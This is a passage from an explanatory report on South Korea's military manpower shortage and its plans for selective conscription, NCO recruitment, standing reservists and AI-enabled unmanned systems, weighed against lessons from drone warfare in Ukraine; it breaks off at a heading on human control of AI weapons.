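Early departures explain less of the shortage than recruitment does. About 5,990 staff sergeants left the military in 2021 and 3,370 in 2025, a fall from 14 to 12 per cent of those serving. The number of new staff sergeants has therefore fallen because too few people join, not because more of them quit. These figures cover only the most junior rank, so they don't show how many experienced sergeants left.

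The headcount understates how much the shortage weakens the armed forces, because a squad can train with eight conscripts instead of nine but cannot easily do without its sergeant. The ministry said in the report Choo released that the lack of officers could cause operational difficulties if it continues.

### Disbanded and merged units

The military has responded partly by closing units. The number of divisions fell from 59 in 2006 to 42 in 2025, according to News Central. That count must include other large formations, because the army had only 39 divisions when the government planned to reduce them to 33. Militarnyi describes the 17 lost units as "divisions and other large units".

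Some of these closures were part of the planned reduction, so the shortage of 50,000 soldiers did not cause all of them. Merging units makes sense when manpower is short, because two half-empty divisions still need two headquarters and two sets of support troops. But the border with North Korea is as long as before, so the remaining divisions have more ground to cover or, if the closures were all in the rear, fewer troops behind them.

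The ministry also plans to merge some army corps, which each command several divisions. Observers expect these to include the Capital Corps and the Capital Defense Command, which protect Seoul and its approaches, NewsTomato reported. Front-line divisions would keep at least 90 per cent of their posts for active soldiers. Battalions in divisions that the army brings to full strength only in wartime would consist entirely of reservists.

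A ministry official admitted that earlier reforms cut troops too abruptly and caused difficulties. The ministry now wants to make small cuts each year, in three stages up to 2040. The steady supply of conscripts until 2035 makes this possible, provided the ministry starts before the sharp drop that follows.

### How many soldiers South Korea needs

There is no agreed figure for the shortage. A team of South Korean researchers argued in July 2025 that the country needs at least 500,000 soldiers to defend against a North Korean attack. They based this number on North Korea's estimated 1.3 million active troops, and wrote that the imbalance left the South in a "structurally difficult position to succeed in defence".

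The researchers treat 500,000 soldiers as a minimum, but earlier governments chose that number as a size the military could shrink to. In the 2020 white paper, advanced technology was supposed to make the reduction safe.

Lee's defence ministry expects machines, reservists and civilian workers to make up for the cut to about 350,000 active troops. But it ties the cut to the falling number of available men and has not published a calculation of how many soldiers a war would require. The plan is mainly an estimate of how many people the military can get, which is necessary but does not answer the researchers' argument.

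The argument for 500,000 troops also has weaknesses. The South now has 450,000 troops and faces 2.9 North Korean soldiers for each of its own. That ratio would be 2.6 with 500,000 troops and 3.7 with 350,000. A military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through, which would put the South's minimum near 430,000. But the rule applies to a single battle, where the attacker can concentrate its forces, and is a poor guide to national totals. Those totals leave out American troops, reservists, air power and the North's nuclear weapons, and they include the many North Korean soldiers who spend much of their service on farms and building sites. The ratios support the view that fewer soldiers means more risk, but they cannot show that 500,000 is the minimum.

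The ministry's plan would also move the shortage from conscripts to volunteers. The ministry wants officers and NCOs to make up 63 per cent of the active force in 2040, up from 40 per cent, although Song noted that this is a goal and not yet an authorised strength. A force of 350,000 would then have about 130,000 conscripts, fewer than the formula gives for either 2040 or 2043, and about 220,000 officers and NCOs, some 40,000 more than today. The military would have to recruit these officers and NCOs from the same shrinking cohorts, and each man who signs up as an NCO would leave one fewer to conscript.

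## Changing who serves: selective conscription, professional soldiers and reservists

Selective conscription (선택적 모병제) would still oblige every able-bodied man to serve, but he could choose between 18 months as an army conscript and four or five years as a technical non-commissioned officer (NCO). As of early December 2026, it is a government plan due to start in 2027, with few published details and no dedicated law. The 2027 budget raises pay and bonuses for new NCOs in general and nearly doubles the number of standing reservists.

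### The two tracks

NewsTomato reported that Lee said in his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026 that young people would choose between short service as an ordinary soldier and longer service as a "technology-intensive NCO", with help towards education and a job. A ministry spokesperson said the technical NCOs would work in manned-unmanned systems, cyber operations and AI, according to Herald Business' *Service terms of four to five years under review*.

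Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said in April that the ministry wanted about 50,000 people who could operate advanced weapons and later use their skills in civilian work. He expected a staff sergeant to earn around 40 million won (about $30,000) a year and senior NCOs 60 to 70 million, The Korea Times reported. Those figures are for NCOs generally, and he gave none for the technical track. He also described conscripts moving into technical posts partway through their service, whereas Lee speaks of a choice at the start, so the ministry may intend both routes.

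The Korean name causes confusion because 모병제 normally means an all-volunteer force. The ministry has said it is not considering one.

| System | Must men serve? | What a man can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | Yes | A conscript term, or an application to become an NCO or officer |
| Selective conscription | Yes | The same conscript term, or four to five years as a technical NCO with specialist training and job support |
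| All-volunteer force | No | Whether to serve at all |
| Hiring more NCOs | Yes | The same as now, with more NCO places or better pay |

The options in the first two rows differ less than the name suggests. Kim and Kang (2026) explain in *They say the selective volunteer system is not a ‘volunteer military’* that men can already become NCOs on a four-year or seven-year contract, or stay on as sergeants when their conscript term ends. The new elements are the technical posts, the training and the link to later employment. If the ministry only renamed NCO places that it already struggles to fill, it would not gain any more personnel.

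Two other reforms, which are easy to mistake for selective conscription, would change NCO careers but not how a man meets his obligation to serve. From 2028 the army will let NCOs move to long-term service if they wish, according to Asia Economy's *Army NCOs Can Choose Long-Term Service if Desired*. The ministry also plans to reduce the enlisted ranks from four to three and expand the NCO ranks to five, Lim reported.

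### A smaller plan than the original

Lee first proposed the idea in December 2016, as mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul. Five years later, he ran for president and lost. During that campaign, he pledged to cut the number of conscripts to 150,000 within one term and raise their pay above 2 million won a month by 2027, according to Koo's *Lee Jae-myung: "Reduce Conscripts to 150,000 During Term"*.

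The experts who worked on the pledge considered a 12-month conscript term. Kim and Kang give estimates for 2040 of about 330,000 active troops with a 12-month term and 380,000 with the present 18-month term. Lee has also suggested a 10-month option. But a ministry official said in July 2026 that the ministry was not reviewing any reduction, so the "short" track is the same length as the present term.

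The government has two reasons for keeping the current service term. A shorter term would reduce the number of soldiers just as the conscript cohorts shrink. It would also make the NCO track less attractive, because a volunteer would serve three to four years longer than a conscript, up from two and a half to three and a half.

Lee still speaks more ambitiously about change than the ministry does. On 24 June he told marines on Yeonpyeong, an island near the sea border with the North, that the government would "minimize conscription", according to the translation of Asia Economy's *President Lee Visits Yeonpyeong Unit*. The next day the ministry's spokesperson said universal conscription would stay. Both statements can be true if the number of conscripts falls while the duty to serve remains.

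### Legal status in December 2026

On 13 August the presidential office said the system would begin in 2027 and the ministry would announce a detailed plan before the end of 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Blue House: "Selective Conscription System to Begin Next Year"*. The government would then revise it based on early results, as *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행* (Yi Kang-jin, 2026) also reported. The ministry does not appear to have published the plan by 5 December.

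The military may be able to start modestly without new legislation, because it already recruits NCOs on four-year contracts and could open technical posts on the same terms. Guaranteeing men the right to choose this route over conscription would require a change in the law. The military currently selects NCOs from those who "qualify and apply", in Yi Whan-woo's words, so it can turn a man down and conscript him instead.

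Ham's account of the enacted budget lists pay, bonuses and savings for junior NCOs but no item for selective conscription. The ordinary budgets for NCO pay and training would therefore probably fund the first technical NCOs. Those budgets could support a trial but hardly 50,000 people.

### What the budget offers new NCOs

The enacted budget raises basic pay by 5.9 per cent for the two lowest NCO ranks and the two lowest officer ranks. A new staff sergeant's average monthly pay, including allowances, rises from about 2.8 million won to about 3 million ($2,250). The enlistment bonus for short-term NCOs rises from 10 million to 12 million won ($9,000). A new savings scheme adds as much as 300,000 won a month for three years, or 10.8 million won in all.

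The pay rise comes to about 9.6 million won over a four-year contract, and the scheme is worth slightly more to someone who saves the maximum. With the larger bonus, the three measures add about 22 million won ($17,000) over the contract, or some 470,000 won a month.

That is a real improvement on a basic salary of 2.13 million won, but it may look less generous to a conscript, who already has his own matched savings scheme. Under the 2025 rules, the state adds up to 550,000 won a month to a conscript's savings, so he can leave after 18 months with almost as much government money as the new scheme gives an NCO in three years.

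Money also doesn't address some of the causes of the shortage. People inside and outside the military told Kim and Kang that postings far from big cities deter applicants. Kim Jong-dae, a former lawmaker and military affairs specialist, said the government should also consider that isolation and how much respect NCOs receive as professionals.

### Why the machines need people who stay

The ministry wants about 30 times as many drones and other unmanned aircraft by 2040, though it has not published how many it has now. Song notes that these aircraft will need crews, mechanics, analysts and people to protect the communications network from jamming and cyberattack. He writes that the ministry wants a larger share of officers and NCOs so that experienced people can fill jobs that require long training.

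Suppose a sensor technician needs six months of training. An 18-month conscript then has 12 months left to do the job, while an NCO on a five-year contract has 54. To fill one such post with conscripts for five years, the army would have to train five of them one after another, for a total of 30 months of instruction instead of six, and none would have more than a year's experience in the job.

The argument doesn't apply to every machine, since the army already plans to teach every conscript to fly a small drone, and watching a camera screen takes little training. It is much stronger for repair, networks, data analysis and large aircraft. Fifty thousand NCOs is a plausible order of magnitude for such work, but the ministry has not shown how it arrived at the number.

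Civilian employers want the same skills. South Korean industry was short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, according to an industry ministry survey that Song cites. The promise of a civilian career should attract recruits, but it also encourages them to leave when their first contract ends. Some in the military also worry that NCOs who spend too much time on specialist courses might neglect their military duties.

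### Will enough people volunteer?

A force of 50,000 technical NCOs serving four or five years each would need 10,000 to 12,500 recruits a year. If only men volunteer, that is 4 to 5 per cent of today's 20-year-old men and 7 to 9 per cent of the 2040 cohort.

The army has found recruiting even harder than the military as a whole has. It filled 95 per cent of its NCO places in 2020 but 42 per cent in 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Army NCO recruitment rate plummets below 50% over last five years* (2025). Kim and Kang report that 4,917 army NCOs left in 2025 and only 1,470 received commissions that year.

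Countries that gave up conscription have had similar trouble. Germany suspended it in 2011 and aimed for 203,000 active troops by 2025, but had only 184,000 in May 2022. Kim Jong-dae said Taiwan filled its ranks only after raising pay to twice a graduate's starting salary. He concluded that South Korea should introduce its system step by step. The comparison has limits, since South Korea would still have conscripts if too few people volunteered, though its technical posts would go unfilled.

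If the ministry did reach 50,000, the gain in numbers would be smaller than it looks, because each volunteer is a man who would otherwise have served 18 months:

50,000 − (10,000 × 1.5) = 35,000 extra people in uniform with five-year terms

50,000 − (12,500 × 1.5) = 31,250 extra with four-year terms

Either result would cover well over half of the current shortage of about 50,000. But both depend on the assumption that none of the recruits would otherwise have become ordinary NCOs. A better-paid technical track could easily draw people away from the infantry, which needs sergeants to lead squads and cannot replace them with network engineers.

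### Cost, fairness and readiness

At 40 million won each, 50,000 technical NCOs would cost 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) a year in pay, or 2.8 per cent of the 2027 defence budget. They would replace 15,000 to 19,000 conscripts, whose pay would offset less than a quarter of that cost. Housing, pensions and training would cost extra. Kim and Kang also expect better treatment of NCOs to cost trillions of won. South Korea could afford the NCOs' pay, which is close to the one-year increase that the cabinet requested for KF-21 production, but it would have to keep paying them after the fighter order was complete.

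Yoo Seung-min, a former People Power Party lawmaker, objects that the track a man takes would depend on money. He wrote that poverty could turn the system into "a forced choice to volunteer". Supporters reply that every man, rich or poor, would still serve, which is the main difference from an all-volunteer force. Jeong Han-beom, a professor at the Korea National Defense University, said the aim was to give young people a chance to learn advanced technology and build careers.

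Yoo's objection is weaker here than against a volunteer army, because wealth would not exempt a man from the 18 months. It still applies in part, since a steady salary matters most to those who have no other offer. Seo Bok-kyung, a political scientist, pointed to a different inequality. The ministry is expected to prefer applicants who studied AI, security or other IT subjects, which would put many school leavers and humanities students at a disadvantage. If she is right, the scheme would pass over some of the people Jeong hopes it will help.

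Yoo also doubted that the military could remain a strong fighting force under the new system, Herald Business reported. The ministry's decision to keep the 18-month term partly addresses that concern, because the number of conscripts would not drop suddenly. In the first years, however, the military would be sending instructors and promising recruits to new technical courses while still short of sergeants. A small first intake would limit the damage if the courses or job placements went badly.

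### What a standing reservist does

Each standing reservist holds a particular post in a particular unit. Short-term members may serve for 15 days a year and long-term members for up to 180.

The budget raises the number of standing reservists from 3,700 to 7,000, and reservists called up for training will receive more compensation. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%* (2026) misleadingly calls the standing reservist positions "full-time reserve" posts. Their old Korean name, 비상근예비군, means a reservist who is not full-time. The ministry is amending two laws to replace it with 상비예비군, "standing reservist".

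In May 2026, the army advertised 17 long-term reservist posts through the defence ministry's notice *'26년 육군 장기 상비예비군(비상근예비군) 3차 수시모집 및 선발 공고* (2026). One was operations chief of a transport battalion, a job normally held by a major. Several were in divisions that have few active soldiers in peacetime and fill up with reservists in war. Such a division needs somebody who already knows its equipment and plans when the other reservists arrive.

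The marines wanted eight people with a background in drones for 15 days' service, according to the ministry's *'26년 해병대 장·단기 상비예비군 수시(2차)모집 및 선발 공고* (2026). Applicants could qualify with a drone licence, a job in the industry, a relevant degree course or past service in a military drone unit. This is a cheap way to get trained operators, because civilian employers and universities keep their skills up to date for the rest of the year.

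The increase of 3,300 equals 6.6 per cent of the troop shortage by headcount, but far less by days worked:

3,300 × 15 days ÷ 365 = about 140 people on duty all year

3,300 × 180 days ÷ 365 = about 1,630 people on duty all year

The true figure is between the two and depends on how many of the new posts are long-term. In peacetime, the increase would cover at most 3 per cent of the shortage. In a war the reservists would serve every day, so all 7,000 would count.

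The ministry's reserve policy for 2026 to 2040 aims to make the reserve almost as strong as the standing forces. The ministry wants 50,000 standing reservists by 2040, seven times the 2027 number. Civilian employers would have to release these reservists, including long-term members for up to half the year, and arranging this may be harder than funding the expansion.

### Conscripting women or lengthening service

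In October 2026 the opposition lawmaker Yoo Young-ha called for a debate on conscripting women. The constitution gives all citizens a duty of national defence, but the Military Service Act conscripts only men. The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld that rule in September 2023, but acknowledged that falling births could widen the debate about drafting both sexes.

Conscripting women would produce by far the largest increase. About 132,000 girls were born in 2020. If 80 per cent of them served for 18 months, as men do, they would add about 158,000 conscripts in 2040 to the 168,000 men expected under present rules. The state would need more barracks and would take young women out of study and work, as it now does with men. It could call up only some of those eligible, as Norway and Sweden do, where both sexes are liable but the military chooses only the minority it needs.

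Lengthening service would be quicker, but a 24-month term would add only about 56,000 conscripts in 2040, roughly a third as many as drafting women would. The government could probably restore a two-year army term without a new law, because the Military Service Act already sets two years and lets the government shorten it by up to six months. A longer term would also make a four-year NCO contract seem shorter by comparison, but every conscript would have to serve an extra six months.

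Speakers had already proposed both ideas in May 2023, at a forum that an association of retired generals helped organise. The defence ministry said at the time that it was not considering either.

Drafting women and lengthening service would both supply more conscripts, whereas the ministry's 2040 plan needs fewer conscripts and more volunteers. The ministry needs neither measure if it can recruit enough professionals, but a shortfall would make both much harder to avoid. Even then, conscripts serving two years would be poor substitutes for sergeants with ten years' experience.

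### Public opinion

South Koreans were evenly split on conscription when Gallup Korea polled about 1,000 adults in late May 2021. Forty-two per cent wanted to keep it, and 43 per cent wanted to replace it with a volunteer force. Asked who should be liable under conscription, 47 per cent said only men and 46 per cent said both men and women. Both gaps are within the margin of error, which is about three points for a sample of that size.

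The poll is a weak guide to public opinion on Lee's plan. It is more than five years old, and it offered conscription and volunteering as alternatives, while selective conscription combines them. Supporters of either system could back the compromise or find it inadequate. The wording of any new poll will also matter, since a question about "choosing" how to serve is likely to get more support than one that mentions the conscript term staying at 18 months.

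## Can AI make up for fewer soldiers?

AI and unmanned equipment could let South Korea guard its border, scout and move supplies with fewer soldiers. They are unlikely to make up for all of the 100,000 active troops the defence ministry plans to cut by 2040, and they would help least if the South had to occupy the North.

The ministry calls the force it wants in 2040 a "manpower-saving" structure strengthened by AI-based manned-unmanned combined systems, according to Song. The argument for it depends on five premises:

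1. The force will shrink whatever policy the government chooses.
2. Machines, or fewer people with machines, can do enough of the military's work.
3. The machines will arrive before the soldiers are gone.
4. They will keep working against an enemy that jams, deceives and destroys them.
5. The military can find the people to operate and repair them.

### Premise 1: the force will shrink anyway

Official forecasts have been too optimistic. Yang's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* reports that the National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses spending for lawmakers, expected the military to have trouble keeping 500,000 troops from 2025. By July 2025, the military had only 450,000. A 2022 document from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense predicted 350,000 to 365,000 troops in 2040 under the present rules. The ministry's plan for about 350,000 matches the low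 end of that forecast.

But the size of the military depends on whom the government conscripts as well as on the birth rate. If South Korea conscripted women on the same terms as men, it would have about 326,000 conscripts in 2040. Adding today's roughly 180,000 officers and NCOs gives about 506,000. The country could therefore keep half a million troops, though doing so would heavily burden young women and the economy. The premise that troop numbers must fall holds only for the policies that President Lee's government is willing to adopt.

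### Premise 2: machines can do enough of the work

The ministry's own figures give a rough idea of how much work machines would have to take over. Its plan cuts active troops by 100,000 but the whole defence workforce by only 60,000, because standing reservists are to increase from 3,700 to 50,000. Those 46,300 extra reservists would serve between 15 and 180 days a year:

46,300 × 15 ÷ 365 = about 1,900 people on duty all year

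46,300 × 180 ÷ 365 = about 22,800 people on duty all year

Even the higher figure leaves the peacetime work of some 77,000 soldiers to be covered. The planned cut in GOP guards would account for 16,000 of them if it succeeds. The military could drop some of the remaining work by merging units, and give some to private guards and the Coast Guard. Machines would have to do the rest, and the ministry has not said how much that is.

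Korean research offers some support. *The Impact of Automation on Combat Effectiveness* simulated battles between two groups of fighters, using a model adapted from ecology. Unmanned units consistently beat human ones, but they needed a lot of maintenance and repair. Such a model can show how repair affects a fight, but which side wins depends on the strengths the researchers give each one.

*South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the army also wants robots and AI in its maintenance, supply and medical units. These units are promising places to reduce the number of soldiers needed, because much of their work is repetitive and happens away from the enemy.

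The army's ideas for using robots in combat are closer to assisting soldiers than replacing them. At a demonstration in Yangpyeong on 14 October 2026, a drone, an unmanned vehicle and four-legged robots advanced through smoke ahead of the troops. The purpose was to expose soldiers to less danger, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026), but soldiers still had to advance behind the machines. Today's robots also can't carry much, especially on rough terrain, and much of the Korean front is mountainous. The four-legged Vision 60 weighs 50 kilograms and can carry 20 on flat ground, but its recommended load on rough terrain is about 10, according to Choi Ran's *땅·하늘·바다에도…사람 대신 무인체계가 등장하는 시대* (2026).

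### What drones replaced in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best available test, because it is short of soldiers, faces a larger enemy and has used machines wherever it could.

Ground robots have taken over supply work fastest. They completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, or about 800 a day, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In November a battalion commander in the Third Army Corps said robots handled about 80 per cent of the corps's frontline supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*. The corps has pioneered the use of ground robots, so its share is probably well above average.

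*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which draws on fieldwork by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, describes robots that evacuate the wounded. They wait 2 to 5 kilometres behind the forward positions, and a driver in the brigade's rear steers each one remotely. The robots move at only 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, so a two-second video delay does little harm. A repair team lives in a dugout near the robots, and aerial drones watch the route. Each robot replaces the driver and stretcher-bearers on the most dangerous stretch, but the whole operation still needs several people.

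Drones also now do much of the killing in Ukraine. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says his units cause more than a third of Russian casualties despite being a small fraction of the military, The Kyiv Independent reported. His figures may be right, but he has an interest in their being high. In *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Mick Ryan warned that much of the data on drones comes from drone units competing for resources.

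Holding a position is harder to automate. Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that, according to Ukrainian officers, one remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier beside it, though it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. A year later, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) argues that the loss will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attack may get through. That may be right, but no army can yet plan on such an attack succeeding.

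### What still needed infantry

On visits up to October 2025, Ryan found that Ukraine's brigades typically have one or two drone battalions and three to five infantry battalions. He concluded that drones extend what soldiers can do but cannot replace a soldier holding ground. RUSI's researchers reached the same conclusion about infantry.

In RUSI's description of a successful attack, drones spend several days surveying a sector, mining its supply roads and pinning the defenders down, but infantry must then enter the trenches. One soldier covers the trench, another throws grenades and a third watches the sky. Afterwards, fresh infantry dig new positions and stay there.

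Machines do help an army do more with those soldiers. Ukrainian officers estimate that successful attacks of this kind result in casualties of 5 to 10 per cent of the force, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed assaults by other methods. An army that loses fewer people needs fewer replacements, so machines can substitute for some soldiers even if the first attack needs just as many.

Ukraine's front line is thin because the army is short of infantry, not because drones have made them unnecessary. Some sectors have as few as six infantry per kilometre, and combat brigades are short of about 100,000 trained infantry, according to the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, whose comments Trench Art reported. Positions can be a kilometre apart. Russian soldiers slip through the gaps in groups of two to five, then look for headquarters and drone crews. RUSI blamed Ukraine's shortfall in recruits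 for leaving its defences weak enough for this to work.

South Korea would have more troops per kilometre of front than Ukraine. Ukraine has about a million people in its armed forces for a front of 700 miles (1,130 kilometres), or roughly 900 per kilometre. South Korea would have 350,000 for about 250 kilometres, or 1,400 per kilometre. These totals include sailors, pilots and clerks, but they suggest that 350,000 troops are not necessarily far too few for defence.

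South Korea has far less room to retreat than Ukraine. Ukraine's drones wear down attackers across a belt about 30 kilometres deep, and its army can give up some land to gain time. The centre of Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, so a similar belt on the southern side would reach more than halfway to the capital. South Korea would therefore need to stop an attack sooner and give up less land.

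### If North Korea collapsed

An occupation is a much harder case for machines. If the North's government fell, South Korean troops might have to secure nuclear weapons, disarm soldiers, distribute food and keep order among about 26 million people. In 2011 the American scholars Bruce Bennett and Jennifer Lind estimated that this would take 260,000 to 400,000 ground troops, even if the collapse were fairly peaceful. A common planning rule of 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants gives a higher number:

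26,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 520,000

Earlier reform plans put South Korea's navy and air force at about 135,000 people. If they stayed that size, a total force of 350,000 would leave 215,000 for the army. That is fewer than Bennett and Lind's lowest estimate, and some of the army would have to stay in the South.

Drones could watch roads and the Chinese border, and robots could clear mines, but most of the work is dealing with people. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia, arguing against enthusiasm for drones in general, pointed out that they cannot search people at checkpoints and struggle to take prisoners. That point is strongest for this kind of work, where a camera can find a crowd outside a food depot but somebody has to calm it, share out the food and decide whom to arrest.

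South Korea's best answer to this problem is its reserve, which is several times larger than its active force. South Korean soldiers also speak the language, unlike the Americans in Iraq, and some North Korean police and soldiers might keep working under new orders. But reservists have jobs and families, and an occupation could last for years. The plan for 50,000 standing reservists therefore matters more in this scenario than the plan for thirty times as many drones.

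### Premise 3: the machines will arrive in time

In its 2020 white paper, South Korea also counted on technology to make up for fewer troops. Two years later, the ministry admitted that the reforms begun in 2006 had shrunk the military but done little to replace troops with advanced weapons. It partly blamed a gradual reform process that could not adopt new technology quickly. This assessment came from a new government promoting its own reform, so it had a reason to be harsh. Still, troop numbers fell below the planned level, and South Korea would hardly need today's debate about machines if the advanced weapons planned earlier had arrived.

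The usual procurement process is slow because each stage waits for the one before. A service states what it needs, the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve the requirement, and the procurement agency studies whether the project is feasible. Development, testing and production follow. In 2023 the government put the average time from requirement to delivery at about 14 years and said it would halve that time. At the 14-year average, a requirement approved in 2027 would produce a working system around 2041, after the planned cuts were complete. Halving the time would bring delivery forward to around 2034, just before the supply of conscripts starts to fall steeply.

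Fast-track schemes reverse part of the usual procurement sequence. The military first buys a few nearly finished products, tries them in ordinary units and then decides whether to order more. The K-Blue certificate and the simpler requirements for K-LUCAS, both announced in 2026, are meant to speed up drone purchases further.

The military can test equipment quickly and still take years to buy it. The army tried out two unmanned ground vehicles from Hyundai Rotem under a fast-trial scheme in 2021, but the procurement agency did not choose a vehicle for regular service until July 2026. It picked Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET, with deliveries due from 2028. That date is now in doubt because the cabinet refused nearly all the money requested for 2027.

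The table sets the published dates for machines beside the changes in the force.

| Year | Machines due | The force |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ground vehicle chosen | 450,000 active troops, about 50,000 short |
| 2028 | First ground vehicles; small attack and scouting drones begin to arrive in quantity | – |
| 2029 | About 60,000 training drones | Target for transfer of wartime control |
| 2030 | More than 20,000 expendable drones; K-LUCAS due before this year | – |
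| 2035 | Hanwha's target for fully autonomous missions | Conscript numbers begin to drop quickly |
| 2040 | About 30 times today's drone force; AI watching most of the GOP | About 350,000 active troops |

Cheap drones will probably arrive in time, but the machines most likely to replace soldiers, such as the border system and self-driving vehicles, have later or less certain dates. Arthur reported that South Korea also hopes to take over wartime control by 2029. Its generals may therefore start leading the combined defence while most of the new equipment is still on order.

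The ministry could protect itself against delays by cutting posts only after the machines that replace them have passed their tests. It has promised such reviews for the GOP, but falling birth numbers will reduce the supply of conscripts after 2035 whether or not the machines pass.

### Premise 4: the machines will work against an enemy

Russia jams so effectively that only about 30 per cent of Ukrainian drones get through its defences, according to The Reset's *Drone Wars*. At that rate, 6,000 of South Korea's 20,000 expendable drones would get through. The article is a commentary, and the rate must vary by place and month, but planners would be unwise to assume that most drones will get through.

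Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Ukraine's front is about four and a half times as long as Korea's. A Korean war fought at the same intensity per kilometre would use about 44,000 drones a month, so a stock of 20,000 would last about two weeks.

Both sides in Ukraine have found ways around jamming. A drone can be connected to its pilot by an optical fibre, which radio signals can't disrupt, though the fibre snags on trees and power lines. Another method, called pixel lock, uses software to keep the drone aimed at a target the pilot has marked. A Ukrainian commander told RUSI in 2025 that his pilots avoided pixel lock whenever they still had video, because they hit targets far less often with it. It worked better against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas and air defence vehicles.

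AI has improved since then. In November 2026 a Ukrainian unit announced that its ground robot had driven itself almost 20 kilometres (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Troops first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional map, and the AI then drove the route while the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. A robot that steers itself needs a radio link less. The method would suit South Korea, whose army has used the same roads to the front for decades and could map them all in peacetime. Once a war began, though, shell craters would make parts of the map wrong.

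Deceiving sensors can be simpler than jamming them. Russian infiltrators hide from thermal cameras by holding sheets of heat-blocking material away from their bodies. If a North Korean did the same at the fence, the image reaching the GOP's AI would not resemble a walking person. The fence sensors might still detect him, which is a good reason to keep several kinds of sensor.

An enemy can also attack the people who operate the machines. Ryan reported that Russia now treats drone control centres as the most important target on Ukraine's front line. RUSI found that a reconnaissance drone team can have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so it cannot move away quickly. South Korea's operators would be within range of North Korean artillery along much of the border.

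No defence against these methods lasts long. Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of RUSI wrote in 2024 that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to remain effective. If South Korea bought a drone in 2030 and kept it until 2035 without updating it, the drone could fall 20 to 40 updates behind those of an enemy at war. The ministry would do better to buy some drones each year and pay manufacturers to keep updating them than to buy a large stock at once.

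### North Korea's forces and its AI claims

Most estimates put North Korea's armed forces at more than a million people, and South Korean planners often use 1.3 million, which would be one in 20 inhabitants. Many governments and researchers take their figures from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to a study from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, some Japanese researchers doubt these figures. The yearbook's estimate jumped around the time President Carter's plan to withdraw American troops from South Korea failed and the Reagan administration strengthened military ties with Seoul.

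The timing is suspicious, but it does not show what the right number is. If the North had a million troops, it would still heavily outnumber a South Korean force of 350,000, by 2.9 to 1 instead of 3.7 to 1.

In 2026 North Korea also claimed to have used AI in a precision-guided torpedo system and an intermediate-range hypersonic missile, Hürriyet Daily News reported. North Korea is the only source for these claims. "AI" could mean software that recognises a ship from its sound or corrects a missile's course, or it could be little more than a label.

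Similar doubts apply to North Korea's conventional weapons. The country showed off a new tank and two destroyers of about 5,500 tonnes in the first half of 2025. In a brief for the Asan Institute, Cha Du-hyeogn (2025) wrote that nobody had verified how well the new tanks, submarines and destroyers perform, or whether they carry their key equipment.

North Korea's ability to disrupt other countries' equipment is better established. The North has repeatedly jammed satellite navigation in the South since 2010, affecting aircraft and ships. Its soldiers also fought for Russia against Ukraine from late 2024, where they faced drones daily. South Korea should expect an opponent that knows how to hide from drones and interfere with them, even if the North's AI torpedo turns out to be ordinary.

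### Premise 5: the people can be found

In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake writes that most of Ukraine's cheap drones need one operator each, and that older, larger types can need 150 to 200 people, including repair crews, for sustained operations. He argues that one person should supervise several drones, as the operator of a swarm does.

Having each operator supervise several drones could save many soldiers. If South Korea wanted 3,000 small drones in the air at all times, with operators working in three shifts, it would need 9,000 operators at one per drone, but 1,800 if each supervised five. However, it is safer to plan for 9,000 until swarm software works under jamming. The American Prospect argued that without true autonomy, drones "simply move manpower around".

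Russia's plans suggest that a drone war can require a lot of manpower. Russia aims to have about 165,000 people in its drone forces by the end of 2026, roughly three times as many as before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia building a 165,000-strong drone army. We cannot afford to stop*. That is nearly half the active force South Korea expects to have in 2040. The number comes from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, who was making the case for his own drone units, but the Estonian intelligence service also expects Russia to form around 190 unmanned-systems battalions.

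Drake estimated that training a pilot takes three to four weeks, about 5 per cent of a conscript's 18 months of service. Repair, networks and software take much longer to learn, and Song noted that civilian industry is also short of people with these skills, including 6,561 in software alone at the end of 2024.

The ministry's answer is its plan for 50,000 technical NCOs, but the military fills only about three-fifths of its ordinary NCO places. Russia's experience suggests the ministry could attract more recruits by guaranteeing them a technical post in their contracts. UNITED24 Media reported that Russia began recruiting students for its drone forces in January 2026, but the contracts did not guarantee that recruits would stay out of the assault infantry, and many were reluctant to sign. A South Korean recruit faces nothing so dangerous in peacetime, but he may fear spending five years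 leading an infantry squad because it lacks a sergeant. A guarantee would, however, leave commanders with less freedom to move people where the shortage is worst.

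## What limits apply to AI weapons

South Korea appears to have no published law or directive requiring a person to approve each attack by an AI weapon. The AI Basic Act, its general AI law, exempts defence, and parliament does not appear to have passed a separate defence AI bill by early December 2026. The laws of war still apply, but they do not specify how closely a person must supervise these weapons.

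### Degrees of human control

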